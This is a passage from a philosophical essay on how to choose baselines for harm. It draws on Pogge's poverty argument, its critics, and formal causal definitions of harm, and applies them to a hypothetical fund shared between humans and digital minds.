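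Someone who defines harm as giving people less than they are owed can use part of this reply. A definition isn't faulty just because it means the same as the word it defines. But this only defends the definition, and the trustee objected to an argument that used it. We can correctly define a bachelor as an unmarried man, but if a court is trying to find out whether a man secretly married, a lawyer who insists that he is a bachelor gives it no evidence.

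Another difference is that both sides in the dispute about the fund can accept the idea of affecting something adversely, which is familiar from talk about poems and economies. They disagree about what the humans are owed, so if a definition of harm relies on that, they will disagree about harm too. However, Johansson and Risberg's definition may leave it unclear whether the trustees harm the humans. They think it similarly unclear whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs, since he prevents a gain but leaves Robin as well off as if Batman had done nothing.

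Ben Bradley, who wants ethicists to give up the concept of harm, thinks that our judgements about these cases are "muddied by moralizing", because we are more likely to call an act harmful if we already think it wrong. Johansson and Risberg point out that this would give a theorist reason to discount some of those judgements. Bradley's claim, if true, also weakens the case for moralized definitions. When people start calling the missing 30 units a harm after hearing that the trustees promised 150, they may be expressing disapproval rather than noticing a larger loss.

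### A substitution test

One way to check an argument that uses a moralized baseline is to replace "harms" with "gives less than is owed" wherever it appears. We then look at whether the premises can be established without the conclusion, and whether the argument has become less convincing. Here is an argument that fails:

1. Paying the digital minds anything harms the humans.
2. The humans have a right not to be harmed.
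3. Therefore, the humans have a right to the whole 1,500 units.

After the substitution, it becomes:

1. Paying the digital minds anything gives the humans less than they are owed.
2. The humans have a right not to be given less than they are owed.
3. Therefore, the humans have a right to the whole 1,500 units.

The second premise is now trivially true. The first can be true only if the humans are owed all 1,500 units, which is the conclusion. The original version seemed more convincing because a reader could take "harms" empirically in the first premise, to mean that humans end up with less than forecast, and morally in the second.

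The next argument does better:

1. The trustees made a valid promise to pay each human 150 units this year.
2. They paid each human 120.
3. Therefore, they harmed each human.
4. Trustees who harm recipients must make up the shortfall before paying themselves bonuses.
5. Therefore, the trustees must pay each human another 30 units before paying themselves bonuses.

After the substitution, the third line becomes "they gave each human less than she was owed", and the fourth becomes a rule about trustees who give recipients less than they are owed. We can establish the promise from documents and the payment from the accounts. The rule about bonuses is a separate claim, which someone could reject while accepting that the trustees broke their promise. The argument isn't circular and is as strong as before, so "harmed" was only an abbreviation.

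Sometimes the substitution makes an argument weaker. "We may not harm ten people just to give fifteen others a larger benefit" is easy to accept if we imagine breaking ten people's arms. "We may not give ten people less than they are owed just to give fifteen others a larger benefit" is more open to doubt, since many people would let the trustees pay a small debt late if the money could save lives in the meantime. The first sentence is persuasive partly because it brings to mind injuries that have nothing to do with unpaid shares. Anyone who relies on the constraint against harming must either defend the second sentence or show that the shortfall does damage comparable to an injury. If the missing units cause someone to lose her home, for example, that should be a separate premise.

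The test won't always find a begged question. In the argument about bonuses, a trustee might deny that the promise was valid, perhaps because it committed money already due to the digital minds as wages. Rewording the argument won't settle that disagreement, so we have to ask the trustee which premise they think is false and then argue about it.

### What it costs to avoid each charge

A moralized baseline can avoid a circular definition if the entitlement rests on something other than harm, such as a promise or a rule of ownership. But then nobody can defend the entitlement by saying that humans would be harmed without it. The baseline therefore gives humans no further argument for a larger share, even though some people value it because it seems to.

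A human who claims an entitlement has to give the trustee a reason to accept it, or the argument begs the question. If they disagree only about what the trustees promised, reading the documents may settle it quickly. If they disagree about whether digital minds can own what they produce, they have to argue about most of the subject, and using a moralized baseline won't shorten that argument.

We can respond to the charge of idleness in two ways. We can accept it and use "harm" as a label for not receiving a share one was owed, which is fine as long as we don't count the same complaint twice. Or we can make the term mean more by also measuring how the shortfall affects people's lives. A human who wants the extra weight of that second kind of claim has to prove both that the trustees owed her the 30 units and that her life went worse without them.

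## Checking that the baseline does not turn every shortfall into harm

We can define an entitlement without mentioning harm and still set it so high that hardly anyone receives it. Suppose each human has a right to the largest payment the trustees could make to her. This definition is not circular, but it implies that any smaller payment harms her. If a constraint against harming applies, it permits the trustees to spend almost nothing on anyone else.

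Philosophers have examined this problem most closely in a dispute over global poverty centred on Thomas Pogge's 2002 book *World Poverty and Human Rights*. Patten, in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, calls the view that Pogge attacks libertarian. On this view, we have a strict duty not to harm people but only a weak duty to benefit people we haven't harmed. It holds that people in rich countries don't harm the world's poor, and so owe them little beyond private charity.

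Pogge grants that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help, but he thinks rich countries do harm the poor. He argues that their governments impose trade rules, patent rules and other international arrangements under which avoidable poverty continues. To show that this harms the poor, he has to say what their situation should be compared with.

### Why Pogge rejects the past and the state of nature

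Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, thinks that whether the global order harms the poor does not depend on whether poverty is rising or falling, though public debate about globalisation is mostly about that trend. Similarly, the Nazis would still have violated the rights of the people they murdered in a given year even if they had murdered more the year before.

The philosopher Mathias Risse defended the historical comparison by pointing to large improvements in human well-being over the last few centuries. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge replied by imagining someone who defends American slavery in 1845 by saying that slaves are a shrinking part of the population, eat better than before and suffer less brutality. Even if this were true, it wouldn't weaken a slave's claim to freedom. Risse answered that slavery was different, partly because it gave black people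 an inferior status. Pogge then imagined a law under which anyone who fails to repay a debt on time can become a slave. This law doesn't single anyone out by race, but improving conditions still wouldn't justify it.

We could instead compare the present with what would have happened if earlier institutions had continued. Pogge rejects this baseline too. His counterexample is the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the American South after slavery ended. Black southerners were better off under these laws than they would have been under slavery, but the laws still harmed them. Similarly, even if the poor would be worse off under the trade rules that came before the World Trade Organization, the present rules might still harm them.

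The example is convincing, but it doesn't rule out every empirical baseline. If southern legislatures had not passed the Jim Crow laws after slavery ended, black southerners would presumably have been better off. With that comparison, the counterfactual account correctly implies that the laws harmed them. Pogge could reply that we need a reason to compare the laws with their absence instead of with slavery, and that the obvious reason is moral.

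He also considers a state of nature, meaning life without the institutions in question. Philosophers have described this in many ways, and he sees no principled way to choose among them. He doubts that any state of nature could have sustained the modern toll from poverty-related causes, which he put at 18 million deaths a year, about a third of all human deaths at the time. His most important objection, which doesn't depend on the facts, is that if harming people required pushing them below the level of a state of nature, enslaving them wouldn't harm them as long as they lived no worse than that.

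### Measuring harm against a minimally just order

Pogge instead holds that the global poor are harmed insofar as they are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order. People disagree about what justice requires, so he relies on a minimal standard that he expects nearly everyone to accept. Any institutions that some people impose on others must fulfil human rights as far as this is reasonably possible. We can set out his argument in steps:

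1. An institutional order is unjust if it foreseeably leaves people's human rights unfulfilled on a large scale and a feasible alternative would avoid this at a reasonable cost.
2. The present global order foreseeably leaves billions of people without secure access to basic necessities, to which they have a human right.
3. A feasible alternative would avoid most of this poverty at a reasonable cost.
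4. Therefore, the present global order is unjust.
5. To impose an unjust order on people who would be better off under a just one is to harm them.
6. Therefore, those who impose the present order harm the global poor.

To support the third premise, Pogge cites the World Bank's figure of about 2.7 billion people living on less than $2 a day in 2001. Another 0.9% of the world's output would have been enough to bring them all up to that line. He allows that a deficit may not be reasonably avoidable if preventing it would do great damage to culture or the natural environment. Patten complains that the 2002 book has almost no sustained evidence about what causes poverty. But the argument needs less of this evidence than we might expect, because its first premise is about whether an alternative would avoid the poverty, not what caused it.

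Pogge also asks us to imagine a world whose inhabitants have just come into existence. The powerful set up institutions that give them 80% of everything, while the poor lack necessities that another 1% would provide. He thinks almost anyone would agree that the poor have the stronger claim to that 1%. So someone who rejects the same conclusion about the real world must think that history has strengthened the claims of the rich or weakened those of the poor, and needs to explain how.

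### Patten's dilemma

Patten objects that "minimally just" is ambiguous. It could describe an order with fair rules, whatever their results, which makes the baseline procedural. It could also describe an order in which nobody avoidably falls below a minimum standard of living, which makes the baseline substantive.

Patten illustrates the procedural baseline with Pogge's figure of 18 million poverty deaths a year. If only 2 million people a year would die under fair international rules, we could say that the actual rules cause the other 16 million deaths. This is a modest idea of harm, and Patten thinks even a libertarian would find it hard to dismiss. If rich countries use their bargaining power to get rules slanted in their favour, and many more people die as a result, it seems natural to say that rich countries harm the poor.

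But Patten doesn't believe that fair rules would save 16 million people. Poor countries could still have governments that neglect their poorest citizens, as some rich democracies do. Suppose fair rules would save 5 million people a year instead. The other 13 million deaths would not count as harm by the rich countries. Pogge would have to say either that the rich owe these people nothing more, which is hard to accept, or that the rich have a duty to help them, which is the kind of duty he hoped his argument would not need.

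The substantive baseline covers these deaths too, if some feasible set of rules would prevent them. Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade without tariffs. Everyone in Rich lives comfortably, but some people in Poor fall below the minimum. If Poor alone could charge tariffs, everyone in both countries would be above it. Rich does no harm on the procedural baseline, because the existing rules are fair, but on the substantive baseline it harms people in Poor by insisting on those rules.

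Suppose the wealthy citizens of Poor could also end the poverty with domestic reforms, but refuse. Citizens of Rich could then complain that they count as harming people only because somebody else hasn't done their share. If the baseline depends only on whether anyone falls below the minimum, we can't use it to determine who is responsible for the shortfall.

Patten also thinks that the substantive baseline renames the duty to help without changing its content. On this baseline, almost any affluent person who is connected with a badly off person, and could support some arrangement that would relieve that person's suffering, would count as harming them. Patten calls this "an exercise in relabeling". A libertarian who thinks a duty to help is too demanding has no reason to accept the same duty when it is called a duty not to harm.

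### The circle between justice and causation

In a footnote, Patten raises a further problem. Pogge's 2002 book says we shouldn't judge institutions only by how well people do under them, because it also matters how the institutions relate to those outcomes, including whether they cause them. That may be a good account of justice, but if Pogge also uses it as the baseline for deciding what institutions cause, he defines justice partly in terms of causation, which he in turn defines partly in terms of justice. This is the same kind of circular definition as in the previous section, with "cause" in place of "harm".

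Pogge himself warns against something similar. When a toddler drowns in a shallow pond, we mention the adults who stood by because we expect adults to help, but when street children starve near a tourist hotel, we seldom mention the tourists because we don't expect them to. If we then blame the adults and excuse the tourists because only the adults played a causal role, we are just repeating our original expectations.

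Pogge's solution, as Daskal (2013) explains in *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties*, is to start with an account of justice that doesn't depend on harm. We ask whether people's human rights are unfulfilled and whether a reasonable alternative would do better. We can answer both questions before deciding who has harmed whom, so the definition is not circular. But it avoids circularity only if the minimal standard leaves out causation, and then the standard doesn't distinguish deaths that the rules cause from deaths that they fail to prevent. So the best answer to Patten's footnote commits Pogge to the substantive baseline, and he then has to answer the charge of relabelling.

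According to the lecture slides *An Objection to Pogge*, Pogge replies that he rejects a merely formal standard of justice and regards his human rights standard as a limit on which institutions people may impose, not as a duty to help. *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (Pogge 2005) limits the argument to claims against those who impose an institutional order. If two societies shared no institutions, his argument wouldn't require the richer one to help the poorer.

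A duty not to do something can still require action. In an example from Pogge, your neighbour promises to water your garden while you are away, and then lets the plants die. She has broken a duty not to make promises and then fail to keep them, and once she had promised, she could meet that duty only by watering the plants. Pogge thinks that people who impose institutions on others similarly take on a duty to make those institutions protect human rights. Unlike them, the neighbour agreed to take on her task. Pogge answers that a driver who borrows your car without permission in an emergency owes you for the petrol without having agreed to pay. Libertarians can accept both examples, because the neighbour made a promise and the car and petrol were yours, and still deny that the poor already have a claim to what they lack.

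### Generating poverty and failing to prevent it

Daskal locates the problem in an ambiguity. He compares four duties:

- Don't kill.
- Rescue.
- Don't participate in institutions that kill.
- Don't participate in institutions that fail to rescue.

The last duty is worded as a prohibition, but Daskal argues that it is only about as strict as the duty to rescue. Someone who doesn't think rescuing people is very important won't be troubled by taking part in an institution that doesn't rescue them. In the same way, Pogge's duty could mean "don't participate in institutions that generate poverty" or "don't participate in institutions that fail to prevent poverty". Only the first is as strict as a duty not to harm. Pogge's test, whether a feasible alternative would reduce poverty, is enough only to show that an institution fails to prevent poverty.

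Daskal illustrates this with two isolated societies, the affluent As and the mostly poor Bs, who begin to trade on terms that the As effectively dictate. Some Bs remain poor, although other terms would have ended their poverty at little cost. This shows that the terms fail to prevent poverty, but not that they generate it. To show that they do, we would need evidence of their effects. Knowing whether poverty rose or fell isn't enough, because it might have fallen further without the As or risen for other reasons.

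Two of Pogge's complaints about drug patents seem to fall on different sides of this line. WTO rules keep cheap copies of existing medicines away from poor patients. They also give drug companies little reason to study diseases of the poor, and only 13 of the 1,393 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases. Blocking copies that would otherwise be on sale looks like generating deaths, while leaving a disease unstudied looks more like failing to prevent them. Both count as harm under the substantive baseline.

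Some philosophers think the distinction between harming and failing to help is unimportant when so much is at stake. Daskal quotes Joshua Cohen, who calls worrying about it a "theological distraction from a moral disgrace". But Pogge and Daskal both think that killing a child to gain $80 is worse than letting a child die by declining to give $80. Gilabert (2005) suggests a way to keep the distinction without abandoning poor people whom the rich haven't harmed. The rich have a duty of justice to assist people whose poverty they caused, but they can also have such a duty, which others may enforce, when they didn't cause the poverty. Someone who fails to prove harm may therefore still have a strong claim to assistance.

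We can apply Daskal's distinction to the fund by supposing each human now needs 130 units a year to live. The trustees pay 120, so each human is 10 short. The trustees could have paid every human 130 and still had about 13 for each digital mind. If the digital minds can manage on 13, the trustees harm the humans on a substantive baseline.

| | Before the digital minds | With the digital minds |
| --- | --- | --- |
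| Payment to each human | 100 | 120 |
| Needs, if they were always 130 | 130 (30 short) | 130 (10 short) |
| Needs, if digital minds raised prices | 90 (10 to spare) | 130 (10 short) |

If humans always needed 130 units, the arrangement with the digital minds has reduced their shortfall from 30 to 10. If they needed only 90 until digital minds bid up the price of land and electricity, the arrangement has caused the whole shortfall. The humans could ask for help in both cases, but this comparison supports a claim for compensation only in the second.

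A human could object that the forecast payment of 150 would have covered her needs either way, so the decision to pay the digital minds generates the shortfall in both cases. Whether she is right depends on which event we assess, as with the counterfactual account. Daskal's distinction rules out calling every avoidable shortfall a harm, but we need an empirical baseline to apply the distinction.

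### Applying the same rule to digital minds

Pogge wrote about human rights, but his reasons also apply to digital minds with moral status. People need certain things to live, and others impose the institutions that determine whether they get them. A digital mind also needs things such as electricity and hardware, and the trustees set the terms on which it works. It may have even less chance than a human to escape those terms, because it can't run without a computer.

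So if a defender of humans sets a baseline by some general rule, the digital minds can use that rule too. The table shows the results of three rules when the trustees pay each human 120 units and each digital mind 20. The minimum uses the earlier figures for needs, 50 units for a human and 2 for a digital mind. "Largest possible share" means what each recipient would get if the fund paid only her own group.

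| Rule | Baselines (human, digital mind) | Humans' shortfall | Digital minds' shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed minimum | 50, 2 | None | None |
| Equal share | 60, 60 | None | 40 each, 600 in all |
| Largest possible share | 150, 100 | 30 each, 300 in all | 80 each, 1,200 in all |

The guaranteed minimum is closest to Pogge's standard, and the trustees have met it for everyone. A human who claims that the trustees harmed her therefore needs a more demanding rule, but Patten already found Pogge's standard too demanding to count as a mere duty not to harm. The equal share rule is more demanding, but it helps only the digital minds.

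The most generous rule counts the humans' missing 30 units as a harm, but it also gives the digital minds claims four times as large in total as the humans' claims. The two sets of baselines add up to 3,000 units, twice what the fund has, so they fail the joint feasibility test. As long as nobody gets more than their baseline, every division of the yield produces the same total shortfall, so a human can't use this rule to show that one division causes more harm than another.

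### A generous baseline for humans only

A defender of humans could avoid this result by setting the baseline at 150 for each human and 0 for each digital mind. These baselines are jointly feasible, and only the humans fall below theirs. But the defender would then have to explain why the digital minds are owed nothing and why the humans are owed as much as 150.

One possible reason is that digital minds have no moral status. If so, a digital mind can't have a claim against the trustees any more than a water pump can. But it doesn't follow that the humans own the whole yield. If a town buys an unnecessary pump with public money it used to spend on its residents, they may complain of waste, but they still have to show that the money was due to them before they can call the purchase a harm on a moralized baseline.

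Greater need is another possible reason, and it is compatible with applying the same rule to everyone. In the table, a minimum based on needs gives a human 25 times as much as a digital mind, even though the rule doesn't depend on what either is made of. But it supports a baseline of 50, not 150. A defender could raise the figure by counting more things as needs, such as a large house or frequent travel, but would then have to count comparable things for digital minds, perhaps faster hardware or the means to copy themselves.

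Ownership could justify the full 150. We can check whether it is the real reason by reversing the roles. Suppose 15 digital minds own a fund that yields 1,000 units, and 10 humans raise the yield to 1,500 by working for it. If the defender agrees that these humans are owed nothing, and that paying them would harm the digital minds, they are applying a general rule about owners and workers. If the defender thinks the humans should be paid, ownership alone doesn't explain why the digital minds shouldn't be paid.

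Another check is to imagine, as Pogge does, a world without a history. Suppose the humans, the digital minds and the fund all came into existence this morning, so nobody has saved, invested or inherited anything. A defender who still thinks the humans are owed 150 each can't be relying on past ownership. If the defender now thinks they are owed less, he or she has to say which past events make the difference and show that they happened.

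In the common-sense view of duties that Daskal takes from Pogge, duties not to harm come before duties to help, and duties to help are stronger towards relatives than towards strangers. Loyalty to our own community therefore affects our duties to help more than our duties not to harm, which makes it a weak reason to set a higher baseline for humans. A father may buy schoolbooks for his own daughter and not for the child next door, but he may not take the other child's books. A government could likewise give humans more of any money that nobody else has a claim to, but loyalty to humans wouldn't cancel wages already owed to digital minds.

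The father's daughter could also complain if he spent her lunch money on strangers, because he has a special duty to provide for her. Humans might have a similar complaint against their own government. But a special duty to provide for someone is still a duty to help. If a defender calls every breach of it a harm, Patten's charge of relabelling applies again. The defender then has to show that this duty is strict enough to outweigh the larger benefit the digital minds would get from the money.

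## Recording the loss separately from what is owed

A trustee and a human recipient may never agree about what the fund owes her, but they can still agree that she received 30 units less than she would have if the trustees had followed the forecast. Several philosophers and computer scientists therefore state the loss first, along with the baseline used to measure it, and then ask how much it matters.

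### Worse off than which alternative?

The philosopher Alastair Norcross defended a view of this kind in 2005. In one of his examples, the basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper and chokes a philosopher. If Knight hadn't been learning to control his anger, he would have dismembered the man. As in the tear gas case, the counterfactual comparative account implies that the choking did no harm, because the alternative was worse.

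Norcross answers that the choking left the man worse off than if Knight had walked away and better off than if Knight had dismembered him. On his view, both comparisons are true, and there is no further fact about whether Knight harmed the man, apart from any comparison. His account is contextual because, when we say simply that Knight harmed the man, the alternative we have in mind depends on the conversation, and here it is presumably walking away. Contrastive accounts include the alternative in the definition of harm. On Thomas Bontly's version, an event harms someone if that event, rather than some contrasting event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the state it causes.

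In the fund example, each human is 30 units worse off than if the trustees had followed the forecast, 20 better off than if the digital minds had never arrived, and 60 better off than under equal shares. Norcross could accept all three statements and deny that there is any further question about harm, since he thinks we should rank acts by their outcomes. That position is a problem for anyone who believes in a constraint against harming, because the constraint can't forbid harm if there is no such thing as harm apart from a chosen comparison.

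The philosopher Ben Eggleston defends plain harm claims, which mention no alternative. Everyday speech seems to rely on them. A patient who asks whether a drug harmed her wants a yes or no answer, and everyone involved understands that the alternative is not taking it. But a human recipient and a trustee have different alternatives in mind during the same conversation, so they can't use the context to determine which of them is right.

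### Worse off than if nobody had done anything

Someone who wants to keep plain harm claims needs a rule for choosing which alternative to compare an act with. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, looks for one by examining where existing baselines fail. He concludes that a good baseline holds outside factors, such as an illness, constant and replaces the act with something neutral, which rules out dismemberment. It also allows that an act can be harmful without breaching an obligation, or breach one without being harmful.

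This last requirement counts against baselines set by what people ought to do, for the same reason the prisoner's fair sentence did. If a parent can protect a toddler from a dog only by injuring the dog with a rock, the parent has a duty to throw the rock, but still harms the dog. Conversely, a man who promised his wife to do something nice for her parents, and does slightly less than he promised, has still helped them.

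Immerman therefore holds that you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing to them. He finds support in how people answer complaints. A police officer who says "I didn't do anything to him" seems to be denying the harm, while one who says "I was just doing what I was supposed to" seems to be excusing it. On this account, neglecting a pet doesn't harm it. Immerman accepts this but adds that neglect can still be very wrong.

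Under this rule, as with Frankfurt's subtraction baseline, any payment from the fund counts as a benefit if the humans would receive nothing without the trustees, even 120 units when the trustees promised 150. But if a computer automatically sends each human 150 units unless the trustees step in, the trustees harm the humans by reducing each payment to 120, because doing nothing would have left them with 150 each. The humans get 120 units in both cases, and it is hard to believe that whether they have been harmed should depend on the payment software.

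Immerman also leaves open whether "doing nothing" to a person means having almost no effect on her or means neither harming nor benefiting her. The second reading would make the account circular.

### A default level of well-being

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern 2022) gives a formal definition of harm that leaves the baseline open. Whoever uses the definition has to choose a baseline and defend the choice. The definition was written with self-driving cars and other automated systems in mind, which have no informal understanding of harm to guide them.

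Their definition uses a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how they depend on one another. Factors outside the model fix the starting values. One variable, *O*, is the outcome for the person concerned. A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A default utility *d*, also between 0 and 1, marks the level below which harm is possible.

They first define causation. The fact that a variable *X* has the value *x* rather than *x′* causes outcome *o* rather than *o′* if:

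- *X* actually has the value *x*, and *o* actually happens.
- Changing *x* to *x′* would produce *o′*, perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values.
- *X* = *x* contains nothing superfluous. (This matters only when *X* stands for several variables at once.)

*X* = *x* then harms a person if there is an alternative *x′* such that:

- **H1.** *u*(*o*) < *d*. The actual outcome is worse for her than the default.
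- **H2.** For some outcome *o′*, *x* rather than *x′* causes *o* rather than *o′*, and *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o′*). The act causes her to have a worse outcome instead of a better one.

It *strictly* harms her if a further condition holds for the same alternative:

- **H3.** *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o″*), where *o″* is the outcome that *x′* would really have produced. The alternative would not have turned out even worse for her.

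Holding variables at their actual values deals with cases where something else would have done the damage anyway. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But it didn't actually kill him, and if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

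H3 matters when an act prevents something worse. In another of their examples, an autonomous car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him far more. If we hold fixed that it didn't hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt if it hadn't steered into the fence, so the car harmed him. It didn't strictly harm him, because without the swerve he would actually have been hurt more. Bob may object that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both collisions. If he is right, and we add that option to the model, the car strictly harmed him.

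To apply the definition to the fund, let a human's utility be her payment divided by 150. The actual payment of 120 then has a utility of 0.8. The act is the trustees' decision to pay the digital minds, and the alternative is to pay each human 150, as forecast.

| Default payment | *d* | H1: is 0.8 below *d*? | H2: did the decision cause 120 rather than something better? | Harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
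| 60 (equal shares) | 0.4 | No | Yes, 150 | No |
| 100 (last year) | about 0.67 | No | Yes, 150 | No |
| 150 (forecast) | 1 | Yes | Yes, 150 | Yes |

The facts and the causal model are the same in every row, and only the default changes. But a default of 150 doesn't establish harm by itself. Suppose a fire had cut the yield to 1,200 units and the trustees had given all of it to the humans. Each would again receive 120, below the default, but no available option would have given them more. H2 would fail, so the trustees would have harmed nobody. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about surgery that can only delay a disease. A successful operation leaves the patient short of full health, but it would be odd to say it harmed her.

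They give no general method for choosing *d* and regard disagreement about it as a feature of the definition. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life may be using different defaults. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default includes a tip. They think that default is reasonable in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

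This shows precisely where the disagreement lies but doesn't resolve it. Their reasons for particular defaults also mix the predictive and moral senses of "expect". One reason is that American waiters almost always get tips, which is a fact about frequency. But in the golf clubs case, they set a low default because nothing suggests that Robin is "entitled to expect" the clubs. Someone could defend a default of 150 for the fund with either kind of reason, so a critic would have to ask which kind they were using.

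### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, attach the default to what an agent does instead of to how well off someone ends up. They compare the person's actual utility with what she would have had if the agent had taken a default action. When there is no uncertainty about what would have happened, their measure is:

harm = max{0, utility under the default action − actual utility}

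If we aren't sure what would have happened, we average this quantity over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Benefit is defined the same way, with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the actual action minus that of the default action.

This distinguishes treatments that look the same in the overall statistics. Suppose half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rate is the same, but the first treatment kills nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have recovered untreated (10% of all patients in the model). With no treatment as the default action, the expected harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second.

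Richens and colleagues measure harm and decide separately how much it should count. They subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the decision-maker's aversion to harm. With λ at 0, a unit of harm cancels a unit of benefit. With λ at 4, it takes more than five units of benefit to outweigh one unit of harm.

They write about a single person, but we can extend the idea to the fund by adding up everyone's well-being. Suppose a human gets 1 unit of well-being from each unit of money and a digital mind gets *k*. If the default action is to follow the forecast, paying the digital minds costs the humans 300 units of well-being, all of it harm, and gives the digital minds 300*k*. The payment is worth making only if *k* is greater than 1 + λ. If the default is to pay what the trustees paid last year, nobody is harmed by a payment of 120 to each human, and any *k* above 1 is enough. So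 the choice of default decides whether λ protects the humans at all. (Beckers and colleagues warn that simply adding up harms to different people isn't always appropriate.)

### The drowning soldier

Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition implies harm where there is none. A soldier is drowning, and his officer could swim out to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

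The sharpshooter surely harmed the soldier, so the default utility must be higher than the utility of being dead. But with that default, the officer harmed him too. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer caused his death by staying on the bank. The officer also meets the condition for strict harm, since the soldier would have been no worse off with a rescue attempt. Yet the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, so if we compare what happened with a rescue attempt as the default action, the officer did no harm.

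The same difficulty can arise in the fund. Suppose the digital minds would have refused to work without pay, so that each human would have received only 100 units if the trustees hadn't paid them. Paying the digital minds then seems clearly to have helped the humans. But with a default of 150, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that it harmed them. The digital minds did in fact work, and if we hold that fixed and remove their pay, each human gets 150. The harm isn't strict, because the humans would actually have received less if the digital minds hadn't been paid. Someone who relies on this definition should therefore say which kind of harm they mean. Otherwise, a human could complain about losing money that nobody could have paid her.

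A default utility can also wrongly imply that someone who didn't help did harm. Suppose a human's default is 150 and a rich neighbour could have given her the missing 30 units. His decision to keep the money caused her to have 120, which is below her default, so on this account he harmed her. Richens and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a gift would have prevented a theft. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the context, but the neighbour and the trustees act in the same context. A default action avoids the problem because it can differ between agents. The neighbour's might be to keep his money and the trustees' to keep their promise.

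Default actions have their own difficulties. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If prescribing it is the default action, the doctor counts as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a comparison and need not be what the doctor ought to do, so we can compare the medicine with no treatment instead. But they too leave the choice of default to the user, and they also let the user ignore some effects of an act. For example, ignoring the effect of pay on whether the digital minds work brings back the loss of 30. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the user too much freedom to get the answer they want.

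More recent technical work still measures harm against a chosen alternative. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, define the harm an AI system expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count someone as harmed when an action gives them a strictly worse outcome than a baseline alternative. In their example, doctors treat four patients on two occasions. Operating on everyone both times gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases surgery turns out worse than medication. Using surgery only on the first occasion lowers the total to 29 and halves the rate of harm. The comparison with medication seems natural there. Li and colleagues let the user set the reference action in advance or take it from a baseline policy, so trustees can't use their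 method to decide which policy to start from.

### If every enforced claim is coercive

A record of losses can also include too much. The American legal theorist Robert Hale showed how this happens with coercion. In 1923 he argued against people who thought that markets were free of coercion and that only governments introduced it. His argument runs as follows:

1. To own something is to have a right to exclude others from it.
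2. The state enforces this right by force if necessary.
3. Excluding people reduces what they can do.
4. Therefore, property is coercive.

Hale meant this as a description, not a condemnation. He thought moving control of a factory from its owner to public officials would change who did the constraining but not the amount of constraint. The same reasoning applies to any division of the fund. Whether the law gives the disputed 300 units to the digital minds or to the humans, it will keep the other group from taking them.

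Zwolinski (2026), in *Are Markets Coercive?*, replies that Hale's argument applies equally to our bodies. People have an enforceable right to exclude others from their organs, so a woman who won't donate a kidney would be coercing the patient who will die without it. He treats this as a reason to reject a concept of coercion that puts her refusal in the same category as the worst abuses of private power.

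But he doesn't go back to defining coercion as a violation of rights. He argues that people who call voluntary exchange non-coercive by definition have assumed their conclusion. They also can't use coercion to explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since neither is coercive on their definition.

Zwolinski instead proposes a graduated view. We first identify coercion without making moral judgments, by asking whether someone's power, backed by institutions, restricts other people's options. We then judge how much the restriction matters, giving it more weight if it threatens vital interests, leaves people with few alternatives or concentrates power. Coercion may be serious in a company town, where one employer controls nearly everything, but often isn't in a competitive market with a decent safety net.

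Harm has a similar problem if we can compare an outcome with any alternative. Each of the fund's 25 recipients is worse off than if the trustees had given that recipient all 1,500 units, so a complete record of losses shows everyone losing under every division. The record becomes useful only when we weigh its entries. Suppose two humans each receive 30 units less than forecast. One can apply to several other funds, and the other lives where these trustees control all the jobs and housing. Their losses are the same size, but the graduated view would give more weight to the second person's loss. It could also give great weight to a digital mind's loss if the trustees own the only computers that mind can run on.

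The weighing still needs moral judgements, and probably more than a list of such factors provides. The patient who needs a kidney has a vital interest at stake and may have no other donor, so by those two factors the refusal looks at least as serious as many abuses of market power. The natural explanation for why it isn't is that the woman has a right to keep her kidney. The second step may therefore depend on rights. That wouldn't make the view circular, because the first step doesn't use rights to establish that the refusal restricts the patient's options, but it would leave the dispute about rights unresolved.

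### Being wronged and having a worse life

Garnett thinks the two sides of the coercion debate are partly talking about different things. In the moralized sense, coercion is a wrong. He also describes a sense in which coercion is something bad in a person's life, having to act on another person's will instead of their own, and we can identify this without asking about rights.

A serious loss and a violation of rights can each occur without the other. Suppose a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000 because he sees no other way to avoid starving. If the buyer owed him nothing, the buyer may have violated no right, but the seller still had to serve someone else's purposes to survive. Now suppose a customs official threatens to seize one of a very rich traveller's ties, which would cost $110 to replace, unless he pays a $100 bribe. The traveller pays and has a right to his money back,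 but he could easily have refused, and his life is hardly worse.

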